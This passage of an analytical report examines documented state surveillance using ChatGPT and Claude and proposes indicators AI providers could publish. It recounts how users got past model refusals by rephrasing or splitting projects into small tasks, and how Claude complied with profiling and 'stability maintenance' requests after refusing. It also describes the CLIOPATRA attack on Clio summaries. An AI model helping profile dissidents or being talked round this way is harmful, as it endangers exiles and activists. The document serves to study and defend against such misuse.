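Links between accounts also vary in strength. Anthropic found that two of its Chinese police cases shared a commercial VPN exit point, which many unrelated customers can use. OpenAI had a stronger link in a hacking case, where the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen of the Citizen Lab analysed Anthropic's cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026). According to a Chinese-language summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), they recommend flagging accounts that combine four kinds of request: monitoring a community, locating its members, profiling their weaknesses and inferring their politics. A marketing company might make one or two of these requests, but few legitimate customers would make all four about the same group of exiles.

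Identifying who is behind an account is harder than noticing the abuse. Anthropic states how confident it is in some of its conclusions, and its confidence ranges from low to high even among the surveillance cases it chose to publish.

### OpenAI's cases from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 OpenAI reported banning users who were designing a social media monitoring tool that they claimed was for Chinese security forces. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (October 2025) describes more such plans. One user, who said the client was a government, wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for political, ethnic and religious content. A second user, who probably had links to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings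 with police records and alert officials when people in an undefined high-risk category travelled.

Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring. OpenAI knows from the accounts that someone drafted these plans, but its only evidence that the probe had a government client is the user's own statement, and it could not confirm that anyone had used either tool. Other users tried to profile critics with ChatGPT itself. One asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not include the funding sources or the organisers' names. OpenAI called the cases a "limited snapshot" and thought they reflected individuals using ChatGPT, not institutions adopting it.

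The main case in OpenAI's February 2026 report concerns a user with links to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments and complaints from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign.

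The user's other status reports described what they called "cyber special operations" against dissidents in China and abroad. They mentioned 300 operators in one province, thousands of accounts and more than 300 foreign platforms. All of this is the user's own account of their unit's work, and officials who report to their superiors have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI could check some of it:

| What the user reported | What OpenAI found outside the account |
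|---|---|
| A new hashtag attacking Takaichi | The hashtag on several platforms from late October, with almost no audience |
| A fake obituary and gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian | A 2023 Voice of America article about just such a campaign |
| A website that published dissidents' personal details | A site with the same unusual name, which OpenAI had exposed in 2024 |
| Thousands of complaints that got Hui Bo's X account restricted | A restricted account, but no proof of the cause |
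| Officers posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident | Nothing that could confirm or refute it |

The checks provide stronger support for the claims about what the unit did than for the claims about what it achieved. The user also recorded that fewer than 150 of the unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms (less than 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is more believable than most of the others because it is unflattering to the unit.

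This case is better evidence of digital repression than of AI's contribution to it. The user mostly used ChatGPT to edit reports, and OpenAI found no sign that its models had written the posts it traced. The user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, and with image-recognition software. If so, OpenAI could not observe the most important uses of AI in this case.

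OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is mainly about propaganda, but it also describes how the users of one group of accounts asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download their videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest how to collect it. The users had also asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai. Their vocabulary suggested a link to the public security system, but OpenAI could not identify the institution.

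### Chinese security offices in Anthropic's report

The surveillance chapter of Anthropic's report, published on 10 September 2026, contains ten case studies of operations that the company disrupted between January and July. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new rather than typical, so counting them by country would not show which governments misuse Claude most.

In one case, a single operator ran what was probably an intelligence desk for religious affairs. The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese state labels an "evil cult". The operator gave Claude a template and material in several languages, and Claude produced dossiers in Chinese. Each dossier had headings for the target's China-related activities, scandals and "grab handles", meaning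 facts officials could use as leverage. The operator also collected floor plans of religious buildings.

Anthropic states that the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. This would be striking evidence that AI stops staff numbers from limiting repression, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic can see how many documents Claude drafted, but it does not publish an exact count or define "investigation". It probably learned about the earlier teams from something a user wrote. Account data also support the link to the state, since the documents followed the style of internal security reports and one user claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state.

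A second case covers three users or offices engaged in "stability maintenance", the Chinese authorities' term for suppressing unrest. A municipal cyber police unit used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, to collect material through a web browser, query a government surveillance database and send supervisors daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. This closely resembles what the invented police office does. The evidence is account data, which can show what the unit asked for and received, but not what the supervisors did with the reports.

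A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents and human rights groups abroad. It asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. It then turned the workflow into a manual for its other staff, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The manual is good evidence that the bureau wanted more of its staff to use AI, but it doesn't show how many did.

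The list of ten private citizens came from a user whom Anthropic describes in one place as a police academy student and in another as a police academic. Claude named the ten for "control" and assigned them to categories. Officials were to stop some from petitioning, summon some for coercive "talks" and closely monitor the movements and communications of others. The list comes from account data, but Anthropic offers no evidence that the police acted on it, and a student could have written it as an exercise. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* attributes the choice of targets to the Chinese government, a stronger claim than Anthropic's evidence about this user supports.

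Another operation turned between 15 and more than 30 foreign news articles a day into briefings for officials. Claude scored each article by political sensitivity and put phrases such as "human rights violations" in scare quotes. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor did this for government clients. The fixed schedule, standard terminology and manual with numbered versions are better signs that the work had become routine than the volume is, since one person could read 30 articles a day.

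The most intrusive Chinese case involved Uyghurs in Syria. The user collected messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups with separate software, then had Claude profile people who seemed vulnerable because of money trouble, doubts or separation from their families. Some had relatives in Xinjiang, and only the Chinese authorities could use those relatives as leverage. The user knew no Arabic, so Claude drafted recruitment messages in Syrian dialect and translated replies as they arrived. Anthropic has only low confidence that the user was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than an officer.

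### Iran, Mali and a commercial vendor

Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units and has high confidence that both had links to paramilitary or domestic security bodies. The first unit's parent organisation, which had seven departments, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, but Anthropic cites no outside evidence for that number.

The same unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. These figures are more reliable because they describe work done through Claude. But Anthropic's introduction to the chapter mentions "hundreds of thousands" of posts, which is more than the case study supports.

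The second unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to build surveillance software. Its main product was a Firefox extension disguised as a tool for prayer times. A member of the unit used it to collect the identities of social media users in bulk. Both units also built software for Arman, a central system whose files listed a person's national ID number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, with a separate tab for "action". The units shared no code or staff, so the evidence for Arman does not depend on a single user's description.

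The user of a different Iranian account worked on domestic surveillance and researched US naval forces. The user designed parts of a system that would match licence plates with identifiers intercepted from mobile phones, which could show who was travelling in which car. The user also mapped the relationships within a private Telegram group of 244 members.

In Mali, one subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, recognises speakers by voice even if they change SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption or VPNs. It can also write a dossier on any phone number. The subscriber removed the warrant check from the dossier component at the operator's request. Building such a system would normally take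 a team of engineers.

Anthropic reports that the platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, but does not explain where the figure comes from. This is the number of cards within the system's reach, not the number of people whose calls somebody has examined, and one person may own several cards. Anthropic also cites the US State Department and Human Rights Watch, which have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists. That record makes abuse of the platform likely, but it is not evidence about the software itself.

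The case with the strongest outside evidence involves S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence tools. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that it believes S2T or someone acting for it used. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each author's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. The targets were people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, and the resulting briefings were in formal Arabic.

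In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories described an S2T product based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files. The product's functions closely match what Anthropic saw three years later. The match helps confirm the company's identity, but Anthropic could only infer the customer's identity from the language and style of the briefings. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake social media accounts, apparently for later use.

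### Refusals and bans

The models refused some requests in many of these cases, but they often helped with another part of the same operation.

| Operation | What the model refused | What it provided | What is known about the aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign against Takaichi | The plan | Editing of a later status report | The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Covert interrogation and mass creation of fake personas | Profiles, recruitment messages and live translation | Anthropic banned the accounts and reports nothing further |
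| List of ten citizens | A weekly "stability maintenance" report, at first | The ten names and categories, after a new prompt | Nobody outside knows whether police used the list |
| Two Iranian units | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Much of the surveillance software | Operators had already used the tools |
| Lakana 360 in Mali | No refusal reported | Software design and engineering | The platform runs on local models |
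| S2T | No refusal reported | Analysis of posts and text for fake personas | Anthropic found no later stage in use before the ban |

Refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what it is for. A request to profile a dissident sounds harmful, while a request to repair a database's search page does not, even if the database holds files on dissidents. In another Iranian case, a user was building software to steal data from people inside the country. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it did worse when the user split the project into small web-development tasks spread over several sessions.

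A high refusal rate offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If each rephrased request had an independent 10 percent chance of success, a user who made ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A provider might notice the repeated attempts and ban the account, so protection depends as much on detecting misuse as on the model's refusals. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly in the Chinese police cases. In one case Claude complied after refusing once, and in another it complied across many sessions.

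An office that relies on Claude to read posts every day has to stop or find a replacement when it loses access. A ban has less effect on an office that used Claude to write software, because the office can keep the software. Anthropic acknowledges that banning the Malian consultant ended the consultant's design work with Claude but did not affect the platform, which generates its dossiers with a model running on the operator's own machines.

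Even the first kind of office may recover quickly. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some users had moved to open-source models when the company's safeguards and bans became too much trouble. If many users do this, a provider will record less surveillance after a wave of bans even if just as many people are being watched.

### From drafting plans to daily reports

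OpenAI's cases from October 2025 mostly involved documents about surveillance, such as a project plan, a proposal and promotional material. In Anthropic's cases from 2026, offices used a model for the surveillance itself. These offices had schedules, templates and manuals. In the municipal police case, software also collected the material and distributed the reports. In terms of the three stages, the evidence moved from planned capacity to use.

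The contrast is less sharp in the details. One user in OpenAI's October 2025 report already wanted daily summaries of news of interest to China, including sensitive topics such as the Tiananmen anniversary, and the "key persons" system was still a concept in June 2026. OpenAI's own reports show some movement toward routine use, since the February 2026 user asked for help with periodic status reports, but most of the apparent change comes from comparing OpenAI's cases with Anthropic's.

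Differences between the companies could explain this contrast even if government behaviour had not changed. The cyber police unit used Claude Code, which is suited to building automated processes, while people in OpenAI's Chinese surveillance cases asked a chatbot for text. The two companies may also have searched for different things. A fair comparison would use the same company, product and detection method in both years.

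In the 2025 cases, OpenAI considered its users to be individuals who happened to use ChatGPT for their jobs. The 2026 cases include a bureau's manual and a daily report to supervisors, which suggest that an institution had accepted the tool. In Klein's interpretation, AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. Most of the targets fit this interpretation, since Uyghurs, Tibetans, Falun Gong and Iranian exiles were under pressure long before chatbots existed.

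### More use or better detection

A rise in the number of cases a company catches can reflect more misuse or better detection. Suppose 200 government offices misuse a provider's models in 2025 and the provider catches 5 percent of them, or ten. If it catches 30 the next year, the number of offices may have tripled to 600, or it may still be 200, with the provider now catching 15 percent. Anthropic improves its detection after each case, so the number of known cases should tend to rise even if misuse stays constant.

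A bureau wrote a manual for its staff, and two separate Iranian units built software for the same system. Better detection cannot explain these details, which are evidence that some offices use AI in an organised way. They are weaker evidence that such use is growing, because similar offices might have existed in 2025 without anyone noticing.

Knowing when each operation began would help to settle this. If most of the daily pipelines started in 2026, use probably grew, whereas start dates in 2024 would suggest that detection had caught up. In the same report, Anthropic gives such dates for a Russian drone project, whose users opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the project in mid-May. Anthropic does not publish comparable dates for the Chinese police units.

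Hidden use could also be growing faster than the reports suggest. The Malian platform and, by the user's account, the Chinese "special operations" ran models locally. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, so officials there need a VPN and risk losing their accounts, while DeepSeek and Qwen are free to download. It is unclear why they use American models, and OpenAI could not determine this even for the propagandists in its June report. If they prefer the quality, more may switch to open-weight models as those improve, and a drop in reported cases would then be weak evidence that surveillance had declined.

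None of the ten operations in Anthropic's surveillance chapter belongs to an established democracy's government, but this may partly reflect where the company looks. A user in China is already breaking Anthropic's rules by having an account, whereas a police force in a permitted country can look like an ordinary customer. The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI uses its reports to argue for what it calls "democratic AI", and one of the Chinese campaigns it described in June had attacked the company.

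### How late the reports come

In the Takaichi case, about four months passed between the first request and publication. Anthropic published its surveillance cases about six weeks to eight months after disrupting them, and the misuse must have begun earlier. A provider can act long before it publishes, but journalists, courts and possible victims usually have to wait for the report.

How much warning the public gets depends mainly on how far an operation has progressed when it is reported. Anthropic found S2T's platform at the pilot stage and reported it before there was evidence that the later stages were in use. In Mali, the report came after deployment. The earliest clue may come from users who are still looking for a customer. The user who targeted Uyghurs in Syria had also drafted tenders and brochures for surveillance platforms aimed at Chinese government clients. An AI provider that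 notices such a draft could learn of a planned purchase before any tender is public.

AI companies often cannot warn victims directly. *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* points out that Google and Apple warn their own users about state-backed attacks. But when an official pastes an exile's posts into Claude, the exile may not have a Claude account. Pundyk and colleagues therefore recommend warning whole communities, in a language they understand. A warning to Uyghur journalists that somebody is planning false complaints against their accounts would be useful even if it named no suspect.

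### Other companies and later reports

Other companies' reports are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Pundyk and colleagues think that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have encountered operations like those Anthropic found, but they note that companies do not publish the standardised reports needed to judge this. Microsoft has published categories for hackers' use of language models, and OpenAI applied them to some of its cases in October 2025. In July 2026 Microsoft also described a method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi that Anthropic had seen a Russian group use. Both Microsoft publications help explain AI-assisted hacking, but neither measures how often officials use a model to read citizens' posts.

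OpenAI's later publications concentrate on propaganda. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to update their bosses. This is another sign that AI is becoming part of office routine, though in propaganda rather than surveillance.

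The Citizen Lab researchers want AI companies to treat transnational repression as a threat category separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations. A search up to 8 November found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the researchers' recommendations.

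## Indicators an AI provider could publish

AI companies choose which surveillance cases to publish, so the number of published cases cannot show whether this kind of misuse is growing. Suppose a provider confirms 12 surveillance operations one year and 60 the next, but describes only the ten most striking each year. The published number stays at ten while the confirmed number grows fivefold. Selecting cases for novelty, as Anthropic does, also becomes more misleading over time. By the time a fortieth police office runs a daily surveillance pipeline, the practice is no longer novel, so reports may stop describing it just as it becomes normal.

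A provider can show a trend only if it applies the same rule for what counts to every case in every quarter. Investigators at Anthropic and OpenAI already seem to collect much of the necessary information, but the companies do not publish it in a standard form.

### Confirmed operations and the effort of finding them

A provider first has to define an operation, and one workable definition is a group of accounts under common direction, used on behalf of a state to identify, profile or punish people for peaceful political activity. Counting accounts instead would give misleading totals. According to Anthropic, one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, more than the two Iranian surveillance units had combined. The provider should also give separate totals for high, medium and low confidence, because accepting weaker evidence would raise the count.

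The number of confirmed operations depends on how hard the company looks, so the company should publish it with the hours investigators spent. Suppose a team confirms 10 operations in 1,000 hours, and a year later a larger team confirms 18 in 3,000 hours. The count has risen by 80 percent, but the rate has fallen from 10 to 6 per 1,000 hours. The lower rate does not prove that misuse declined, because investigators tend to find the easy cases first and each further case takes longer.

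Counting hours also doesn't account for improvements in the detection software. A provider can allow for these by running an old version of its detector, unchanged, alongside the new one. Suppose the old version leads to 10 confirmed operations in 2026 and 16 in 2027, while the new version leads to 30 in 2027. Better detection can explain the difference between 16 and 30, but not the rise from 10 to 16. The old detector will miss users who have learned to avoid it, so it is more likely to understate growth than to overstate it. The provider should still publish its total number of users, because if that also grew by 60 percent, state surveillance would be no more common among its customers than before.

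For each case, staff would have to log the hours spent, the detector version, their confidence in the attribution, and the dates the misuse began and was found. If 18 of the 30 operations confirmed in 2027 began in 2025, those 18 belong in a revised total for 2025. Staff should also record where each lead came from. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. A sudden rise in tips from partners would reflect better cooperation rather than a change in governments' behavior.

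### A scale of adoption

A scale of adoption would distinguish an officer who asked about a critic once from a bureau that profiles critics every morning, whereas a count would weight them equally.

| Level | What the provider might see | What it must log |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single questions | Someone asks about one critic or one protest | The task, and whether it recurs |
| 2. Templates | The same headings or instructions, with a different target each time | A fingerprint of the template and the number of targets |
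| 3. Scheduled pipelines | Software sends new material at fixed times | The schedule, and the share of runs that no person started |
| 4. Written manuals | Instructions for colleagues, which other accounts then follow | The manual's version and the number of accounts using it |
| 5. Local models | Requests for help in moving the work to the office's own machines | The model named, and the date when the office's traffic stopped |

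The three linked Chinese police and state security cases span much of this range, but an office need not go through the levels in order. The Malian platform ran on local models even though its builder seems to have worked alone, with no colleagues who needed a manual. The provider should therefore record each feature separately and publish the share of operations that have it.

The time offices take to move between levels may give an earlier warning than the levels themselves. Suppose the typical time from an office's first question to a scheduled pipeline fell from 200 days in 2026 to 30 days in 2027. Adoption would have become much easier, perhaps because offices were copying each other's manuals, even if the number of operations had hardly changed.

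An office that reaches level 5 disappears from the provider's data. The provider could log each operation's last known level and whether a ban ended the operation, which would help distinguish offices that moved to their own machines from those that gave up.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides a precedent for grading cases this way. It scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Its AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) runs from 0 to 100 and adds three parts: the threat the user poses, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. The parts are added because multiplying them would score a case zero if it had no known victim, even if the user had built working malware. The same reasoning applies to surveillance, since a provider may see a finished dossier but seldom learns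 what the police did with it.

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the year. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They scored only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the result may not hold for all the hackers Anthropic banned.

The most useful finding for an adoption scale is that the number of hacking techniques an account uses is a poor guide to its risk. One operation received the maximum score with 30 techniques, though dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. It stood out because its users had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack by itself. A surveillance scale should likewise give more weight to whether an office has connected its AI tasks than to how many it has.

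A single total can also hide how heavily an actor relies on AI. In an invented example, a notorious agency that asks a model one simple question might get 30 points for threat, 10 for the model's contribution and 10 for impact. An unknown contractor with an automated pipeline might get 10, 30 and 10. Both total 50, but only the contractor relies heavily on AI. Publishing the three scores separately would show this difference.

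### Output, joined data and refusals that fail

**Output per operator** most directly measures whether AI is loosening the labour limit on repression. In six hours, an officer in the invented police office could write eight files by hand or check 72 of the model's drafts. A provider could log how many different people an account profiles each working day and estimate how many officials share the account. Counting documents would be less reliable, because an office can split one profile into five reports. Even the number of people profiled is only an upper limit on how many profiles the office uses, since officials may never read some of the drafts.

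**The kinds of data a user combines** show how close an office is to acting against a person. A post reveals an opinion, but linking it to a phone record and an entry in the national ID register can reveal who wrote it and where that person lives. The provider would log only the categories of data, such as public posts, private messages, travel, phone records, biometric data and police files, and which of them a user linked to the same individual. It can often recognise these categories from the column names in a database design, without storing any of the records. The most informative figure would be the share of operations that use records only a government should hold. Such records also suggest that the user is an official, but they don't prove it, because criminals sell leaked government databases.

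**Refusals later overcome** would show how much protection the model's refusals give. For each refused task, the provider would log whether the same operation got substantially the same help within 30 days, and whether it did so by rewording the request, splitting it up or switching to another of the company's models. The refusal rate alone can mislead because it includes refusals that were later overcome.

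| | First quarter | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance tasks requested | 200 | 200 |
| Refused at first | 100 | 150 |
| Obtained later anyway | 40 | 90 |
| Completed in the end | 140 (70%) | 140 (70%) |

The refusal rate rises from 50 to 75 percent, but the offices get as much done as before. The provider also can't see help that users get elsewhere. The Chinese campaign against Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, so the log needs a category for unknown outcomes.

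### Analysing conversations in bulk with Clio

Investigators can apply these measures only to operations they have found. To look for patterns nobody has thought to search for, a provider can have a model summarise large numbers of conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe Anthropic's system for doing this. Suppose an official asks Claude to sort 25 posts by their attitude to the governor. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

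1. Extraction. A model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Its answer might be "classify social media posts by attitude to a politician".
2. Clustering. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are close together.
3. Minimum sizes. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
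4. Summaries. A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining group and writes a title and a short description.
5. Audit. A model checks each description and removes the group if it finds private information. Tamkin and colleagues define this broadly enough to cover facts about a village of 100 people.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about 49 dollars, so a quarterly run would be cheap.

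Clio can find coordination that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but together they exposed a spam network. A surveillance bureau could leave a similar pattern if 30 officers each asked for a harmless-looking translation of posts by the same group of exiles. Across millions of conversations, Clio could also show growth in broader tasks, such as classifying political posts or preparing briefings on public opinion.

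Most surveillance operations would be too small to appear in the public results. Suppose a police unit has 10,000 of the 500 million conversations that a provider handles in a quarter, and researchers analyse a random sample of 250,000. The sample would contain about five of the unit's conversations. If the minimum group size were 50 conversations, those five would be left out or placed in a larger, harmless group such as "summarise news articles". A unit with two accounts could also fall below the minimum number of accounts, even if it produced thousands of reports.

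When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio, they switch off the minimum cluster sizes and the final audit, and a small number of authorised people can trace the results back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that these safety runs also cover some of the traffic from developers who connect their own software to Claude, which the published results leave out. Police surveillance software is more likely to appear in that traffic than in ordinary chats. Anthropic would therefore have to draw an indicator of surveillance from the safety runs and publish only the totals.

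Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and, in the spring of 2026, let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR design their own studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers saw only the grouped results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives several reasons not to treat a group's size as a measure of how common a behaviour is. For example, two runs on the same data produce different groups, and Clio's instructions favour descriptions that make harm explicit. If a question forces the model to name a problem in every conversation, the model will report problems where there are none.

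Each quarter, the provider should have a model answer a fixed question about each conversation, such as "Does the user want to infer the political views of an identifiable person?", with only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Staff would have to check by hand a sample of the conversations that received each answer, because a small change in the model's error rate could otherwise look like a surge in repression. For example, if one conversation in 50,000 is a true case and the model wrongly answers "yes" for one in 1,000 of the rest, a million conversations will yield at most 20 true cases and about 1,000 false ones.

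### Estimating the operations nobody has found

Two providers could estimate how many operations both have missed by comparing their lists, much as an exile organisation and the police could estimate the number of unreported victims. Suppose Provider A confirms 20 surveillance operations in a year, Provider B confirms 15, and three are on both lists. These numbers are invented. B has found 15 percent of A's operations, and if it has found the same share of all operations, the total is 100:

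Simple estimate = 20 × 15 / 3 = 100

This formula tends to give too high a result when the lists share few cases. Chapman's correction reduces the error by adding one to each number and subtracting one at the end:

Chapman's estimate = (20 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (3 + 1) − 1 = 83

Together the companies know of 32 different operations, so the corrected estimate implies that about 51 remain hidden. The standard error is about 29, so the true total could plausibly be anywhere from the 32 known operations to about 140. One more shared case would lower the estimated total to 66, and one fewer would raise it to 111.

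The method assumes that an operation's appearance on one list doesn't change its chance of appearing on the other. Tips between companies break this assumption. Suppose two of the three shared cases are on B's list only because A told B about them. Removing them leaves B with 13 cases, one of them shared, and raises the estimate from 83 to 146. Large, careless operations also make the estimate too low, because both companies find them easily but miss careful ones. Companies should still cooperate, but each must record which cases it found by itself.

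Users' choice of model can make the estimate too high or too low. If every office used only one company's model, the lists would share no cases, and Chapman's formula would give 335 even if the true total were 40. But if A's bans drive offices to B and investigators catch them there, the lists will share more cases and the estimate will be too low. Some users deliberately split their work between models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that users banned by OpenAI typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models.

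Axios also reports that OpenAI recognised a group it had disrupted as one Anthropic had described, so real lists can overlap. Matching them systematically would be harder, because the companies name operations differently and users change their details. An independent body could compare coded versions of email addresses, phone numbers, web domains and templates, so that neither company had to give the other its customers' data. The estimate would still leave out operations that use neither company's models, such as an office that has only ever used DeepSeek on its own computers.

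### What stays out of sight

Open-weight models are the largest gap in these indicators. Providers can see only that a user is preparing to switch to one, when the user asks for help installing it or converting a pipeline to run on it. The number of operations that leave this way would be worth publishing, although it would omit every office that never used a commercial model.

VPNs make figures for individual countries unreliable. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions reached Claude through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers, but Anthropic could identify them because they repeatedly named their employers and locations in conversation. More careful users would not reveal this, so differences between countries partly reflect how careful their officials are. Blocking can also distort the trend over time. If a provider gets faster at closing accounts from unsupported countries,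 it will close some before anyone learns what they are for, and the number of confirmed surveillance operations will fall. The provider should report these closures separately.

One Iranian user got past some of Claude's refusals by splitting a project into harmless-looking tasks. This tactic can also hide a project from bulk analysis. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can miss misuse spread over several requests to different models. They also found that Anthropic's safety software often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material. Translating a dissident's posts looks even more innocent, so providers have to link requests over weeks to detect it, which requires keeping more data about everybody.

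A provider may be unable to count misuse in confidential government work. Anthropic does not keep the conversations of trusted organisations with "zero retention" agreements, and it excludes these organisations even from Clio's safety runs. The contract may then be the only protection against misuse, which is one reason disputes over its terms matter. A provider could still publish the share of its traffic that its staff cannot examine. If that share rose from 5 to 30 percent while confirmed operations fell by half, the fall would not show that surveillance had declined.

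### The objection that providers would be watching their users

A company has to monitor its customers to find out who is watching dissidents. This is a serious objection because police officers and the people who expose them type many of the same words. A journalist may ask Claude to translate leaked police files, a researcher may map accounts that harass Uyghurs, and an exile group may keep a list of officials who threaten its members. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety software wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, possibly because they contain so much personal information.

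Suppose 50 police units and 5,000 journalists, researchers and activists use a provider's model for such work. A detector that catches 90 percent of the police units and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others will flag 45 units and 100 innocent users. Investigators would then read the flagged users' conversations, and more than two-thirds of those users would be people the system was meant to protect. If a government obtained a journalist's notes through a court order or a leak, it could identify a source.

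Defenders of such measures reply that a provider would publish only totals, and Anthropic says its employees cannot access raw conversations when Clio is used for research. Totals can still reveal something about individuals, however. In an example from the company's appendix, 70 percent of a group of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 percent show medium, so the one remaining conversation must show high frustration. Rounding the figures and leaving out small countries would reduce this risk but would also hide some of the cases needed for an early warning.

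Written summaries carry a larger risk. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider who plants conversations in the data can make Clio's summaries reveal another user's secrets. The attack recovered a target's medical history in up to 65 percent of cases when tested on a local copy of the system with invented medical conversations. Anthropic considers the attack impractical because the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's published data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues respond that this audit did not cover attackers who learn of a study in advance, for example from one of its researchers.

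Clio and URANIA both produce written summaries of AI use, but URANIA also offers a formal guarantee of privacy. Such guarantees usually limit how much any one user can affect the result, so they would protect a journalist but also conceal a police unit with a single account. For reporting on surveillance, a table of case counts is a better compromise than either kind of summary because it contains no text that could reveal a secret.

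None of this protects the innocent users whose flagged conversations investigators read. AI companies already read them to enforce their rules, so logging a few more facts about confirmed cases intrudes little further on privacy, but searching all conversations for political content to improve the statistics would intrude a great deal. Providers should therefore base the indicators on confirmed cases, delete the records of people they clear, and give journalists and researchers a quick way to appeal bans.

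### The objection that the figures would serve the companies

AI companies have commercial and political reasons to prefer some findings to others. A company could cite a rising count of Chinese operations to argue for restricting its Chinese rivals or open-weight models in general, or a falling count to advertise its safeguards. It might also be reluctant to report a government that is one of its largest customers.

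OpenAI's June 2026 report shows how awkward this can become, because it described a Chinese campaign against American data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business. According to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, stressed that the debate over data centres predated the campaign and that the company saw no sign the campaign had succeeded. In the same month, Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reported that pro-AI groups were blaming China and its allies for stoking opposition, while critics accused the industry of using China as a bogeyman. OpenAI's finding was cautious, but a company cannot control how its allies use its findings. A single quarterly number would be even easier to quote without its caveats.

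Outside auditors could check the figures by regrading a random sample of cases and publishing how often they agreed with the company. The sample would need to include cases the provider rejected as well as those it confirmed, since a biased company could decide that an ally's operation did not qualify. The 2026 pilot is a partial model for the auditors' independence. Anthropic could review the researchers' work only for accuracy, user privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules, and it altered or withheld less than 5 percent of the results. But those researchers never saw a conversation, and auditors would have to read some, under strict confidentiality rules. The pilot was also slow and took a lot of staff time, so annual audits may be more realistic than quarterly ones.

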